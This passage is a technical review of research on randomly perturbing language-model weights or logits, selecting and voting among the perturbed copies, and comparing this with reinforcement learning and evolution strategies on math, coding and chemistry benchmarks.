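They measured the density at σ = 0.005 on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. It rose with model size for several values of m, although the same σ moves the largest model eight times as far as the smallest. In samples of 500 perturbed copies, the share that at least matched the original model rose from 0% to 64% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target.

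Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. When they trained the network on many kinds of curve, its perturbed copies continued a straight line in many different ways, some of them accurate. When they trained it only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect, and noise could not improve it. Noise hardly changed the output of an untrained network. Varied training data therefore seems to matter, though they leave open what produces the effect in language models.

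The copies that improved on one task often got worse on others. To measure this specialization, Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The result rose with model size. But it would also be close to 1 if the copies were equally able and noise changed a few answers at random on each task, so a high value does not prove that the copies are specialists.

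Chance also affects the density when the margin is small. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 240 perturbed copies of four Qwen2.5 models on 320 GSM8K questions.

| Noise scale σ | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.3% improved | 86.7% | 29.6% | 65.4% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 44.2% | 29.2% | 10.8% |
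| 0.003 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If such tiny noise changed the score in proportion to its size, reversing the noise would reverse the effect, so about half the copies would improve. The percentages in the first row may be erratic because of luck in the original models' scores. Suppose 64 of the 320 answers each have an independent 50% chance of being right. The number of these that a copy gets right then has a standard deviation of 4. If the original happened to get 4 fewer right than average, about 81% of copies would score higher without being any better.

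The results at larger σ are hard to reconcile with those of Gan and Isola. No copy improved at σ = 0.003, and the share of copies that improved at σ = 0.001 fell as the models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The 7-billion-weight model already answered 94% of the questions correctly, which left little room for improvement, and Liang and colleagues did not test the largest sizes. These differences may not fully explain the conflict.

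### Selecting copies and letting them vote

Gan and Isola turned the observation into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Create 5,000 copies of the model, each with random noise of scale 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. On a new question, take the most common answer among the 50.

They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that reward correct answers, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly move the weights toward noise that scored well. All methods used the same amount of training compute. The table gives accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights.

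| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt, 50 votes | Evolution strategies, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% | 75.6% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 69.9% | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
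| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 43.0% | 46.3% |

RandOpt did best on three of these five tasks, but it needs 50 answers to every question, while the PPO and GRPO models in the table gave one. When Gan and Isola applied voting to those models too, the models reached about 79% on Countdown, which cut RandOpt's lead over PPO from 16 percentage points to about 6. Fine-tuning a single model on the 50 copies' answers removed most of the extra computation. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B scored 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the vote and 79.8% for the original model.

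Gan and Isola caution that part of the improvement comes from formatting. In a separate analysis of Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, the voting copies scored 86.7%, including 19.0 points from questions where the original model had the right number in the wrong format and 12.3 from questions it had answered incorrectly. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting. By these figures, the original model scored only about 56% under the strict format check. It scored 79.8% in the main comparison, so formatting probably contributed less there.

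### Noise in one block, or only in the logits

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then perturbed less and less of the model. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% unchanged and 90.8% with voting across copies that had noise in every weight. Adding noise to only one of the transformer's stacked blocks recovered much of this gain, whichever block was chosen. Adding noise to only one component of the first block, such as one weight matrix, recovered at least 85% of it.

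They then left the weights unchanged and added a random number to the logit of each token in the vocabulary. Each copy of the model has its own set of numbers, which stays the same for every token it generates and every question it answers. With σ = 2, the scale they used for this model, a draw of +2 multiplies a token's probability by 7.4 relative to a token that draws 0. Each copy is therefore consistently more likely to produce certain tokens, but the network's internal computation is unchanged. Selection and voting are the same as in RandOpt.

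On MATH-500, the unchanged model scored 63.3%. Selecting 50 from 1,000 copies raised accuracy to 74.7% with weight noise and 81.3% with logit noise. With 5,000 copies, weight noise reached 80.7%, two of the 300 test questions short of that 81.3%. Logit noise therefore needed fewer copies to reach similar accuracy on this test.

Dufour and colleagues also compared the two methods using Gan and Isola's code and settings, with 5,000 copies each. They found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was significantly better in three, all in mathematics, and significantly worse in three, which involved putting story sentences in order or classifying chemical reactions. The table shows some of the results, along with a baseline that uses the most common of 50 answers sampled from the unchanged model.

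| Model and task | Original | Weight noise | Logit noise | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 60.4% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |

(MATH-500 scores are lower here because Gan and Isola's settings allow shorter answers.)

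The count of 22 slightly overstates the agreement. In three of those cases, where Qwen models classified chemical reactions, both methods scored exactly what a model would get by always predicting the most common class. The test sets can also be too small to detect differences of a few points. The comparison rules out a large general advantage for weight noise, but not a small one.

Voting alone accounts for most of the gain in the stronger model. Gan and Isola had reported 66.8% for voting alone with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, while Dufour and colleagues found 92.0%. Different sampling settings may explain the discrepancy. The lower figure made random weight changes appear to add much more than voting could.

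Selection helps more when the original model is weak, as with Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown. It works because each copy's noise stays fixed, so a copy that did well on the 200 training questions may also do well on new ones. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers for every token, so there is no fixed noise to select and reuse.

### How weight noise changes the logits

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity with a first-order expansion of the logits f:

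f(x, θ+σε) ≈ f(x, θ) + σJ(x)ε

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The noise's effect on the output is approximately a shift in the logits, and which weights receive the noise affects only the size and pattern of that shift.

To test the approximation, they ran OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on fixed Countdown text with noise added to its weights. Where the noise changed the model's top-ranked token, the approximation predicted the same new token 89.7% of the time at σ = 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. The approximation is therefore good at the smallest scale in RandOpt but poor at 0.005, the scale Gan and Isola used to measure solution density, so it helps explain the voting results much more than the density results.

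The evidence that a constant shift works as well comes from the experiments, not from the expansion. J(x) depends on the text, so the same weight noise shifts the logits differently for each question, whereas Dufour and colleagues' random numbers never change.

### What single copies gain

Voting can improve accuracy even if every copy is only as good as the original. Suppose each copy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, while no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. The most common answer among 50 independent copies is then right more than 99% of the time. A high score after voting is therefore weak evidence that better models lie nearby. Showing that they do requires testing single copies on new questions.

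On Countdown, the best copy that Dufour and colleagues found beat the original by 11 points on the questions used for selection but by only 2.4 on new ones. The selected copies averaged 69.7% on new questions, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen copies and 67.7% for the original. Such a drop is expected when choosing from so many candidates. If the scores of 1,000 equally good copies varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would usually be almost 10 points above the average.

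Dufour and colleagues also looked for a common direction in the selected noise. The noise vectors were nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence against one, because in a space with billions of dimensions they could share a helpful component and still be nearly perpendicular. Averaging the selected copies' weights is a better test, since it cancels unrelated noise and keeps any shared component. The averaged model scored 68.4% on Countdown, only 1.8 points above the original, and 62.0% on MATH-500, 1.3 points below it.

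*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the results of drawing 1,000 random copies.

| Model and task | Original | Best single copy | Best 20 copies, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, GSM8K | 61.5% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| 1.5 billion weights, MATH-500 | 41.0% | 39.8% | 53.6% |
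| 3 billion weights, Countdown | 15.5% | 18.9% | 50.1% |

They also tried Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores of earlier copies to decide which noise to try next. In one GSM8K run, copies with higher selection scores were also more accurate on new questions over most of the score range. Among the top copies, however, accuracy on new questions stayed near 68% as the selection score rose from about 80% to 88%. Enlarging the selection set from 200 to 1,000 questions gave better copies.

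In one run, a copy of the three-billion-weight model scored 34.5% on Countdown, more than twice the original's score. This is good evidence that a much better model can exist at this distance from the original weights. But later runs never reached that region, even in searches of the same subspace, so models this good do not appear to be common there.

### Wide regions and fixed shifts

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation for why random noise can improve a model. They trained one vector for each layer and added it to the model's internal signals identically for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method whose changes to the signals can vary by input. They conclude that the original model already contains most of the ability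 a task needs, and that making the same change for every input is enough to bring it out.

If so, random noise improves a model when it pushes the signals into the right region, and wide regions should be easier to hit. To measure their width, Gröger and colleagues trained shifts for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input. They rescaled and rotated each shift and recorded how much of its effect remained. At least half the effect typically remained when the shift was between 0.61 and 1.86 times its trained length, or up to 50 degrees from its trained direction.

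They also tried 300 random weight changes for each behaviour, kept the 20 best copies of the model, and counted how many still showed the improvement on new examples. At least one did in 17% of the model–behaviour pairs in the quarter with the widest regions, and in none of those in the quarter with the narrowest. In the eight models where the search succeeded at least once, the rank correlation between the size of a region and the share of successful copies was 0.43.

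This finding links random improvements to a measured property of the model, and it uses new examples without voting. But the link is only moderate, and the search failed in five out of six pairs even where the regions were widest. Gröger and colleagues measured those regions in the space of internal signals, so the results do not directly describe the shape of the loss in weight space.

### Evolution strategies and the number of steep directions

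Evolution strategies combine the noise from all the copies instead of selecting a few. If copy k has noise ε_k and score r_k, one step is

θ_new = θ + (α / Nσ) Σ_k r_k ε_k

where N is the number of copies and α the step size. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied this to all the weights of large language models. Liang and colleagues note that about 30 copies per step are enough for models with billions of weights, which is surprising because 30 random directions give a very poor estimate of the gradient.

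If the score changes linearly with the weights, the distance the step moves in the useful direction is proportional to the gradient's length, and the distance it moves in irrelevant directions is about √(n/N) times as large, where n is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. For seven billion weights and 30 copies, this ratio is about 15,000. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports the same ratio in fine-tuning and explains that the irrelevant movement does not prevent progress as long as it is short enough that curvature lowers the score only slightly.

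By the trace formula, the average damage from random weight changes depends on the sum of the curvatures. The success of evolution strategies implies that this damage is small compared with the gain from following the slope, at least for the task's score and at the step sizes that work.

Liang and colleagues make the stronger claim that a few steep directions dominate fine-tuning, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to model size. As evidence, they measured the average gain from choosing the best of N randomly perturbed copies of a model. With σ = 0.0003, the gain levelled off at 30 to 40 copies on three tasks, and this number did not shift consistently between models of 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

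However, a score with no steep directions could produce the same curve. If the score is linear with slope g, the gain from one copy is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖g‖, whatever the number of weights. The best of 30 copies gains about 2.04σ‖g‖ on average, and the best of 50 gains about 2.25σ‖g‖, only 10% more. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the curve would flatten for any similar distribution. The result shows that random weight changes can still improve larger models, but not how many steep directions there are.

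Their other evidence is that the training score often rises, peaks and then falls when the settings stay fixed. They explain this with a quadratic model in which steep directions improve quickly while noise slowly accumulates in the flat ones. The model requires some directions to be much steeper than others, but the steep ones don't have to be few. The long tail of eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues found in the pre-training loss might therefore also meet this requirement.

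Liang and colleagues give more direct evidence in an appendix, where they estimate the curvature of the GSM8K score after averaging it over random noise in the weights. The curvature was concentrated in relatively fewer directions in larger models. They call this a proxy and don't claim that larger models have fewer steep directions. The estimate covers one task and one noise scale, and the curvature of an averaged score can differ from that of the loss at the trained weights.
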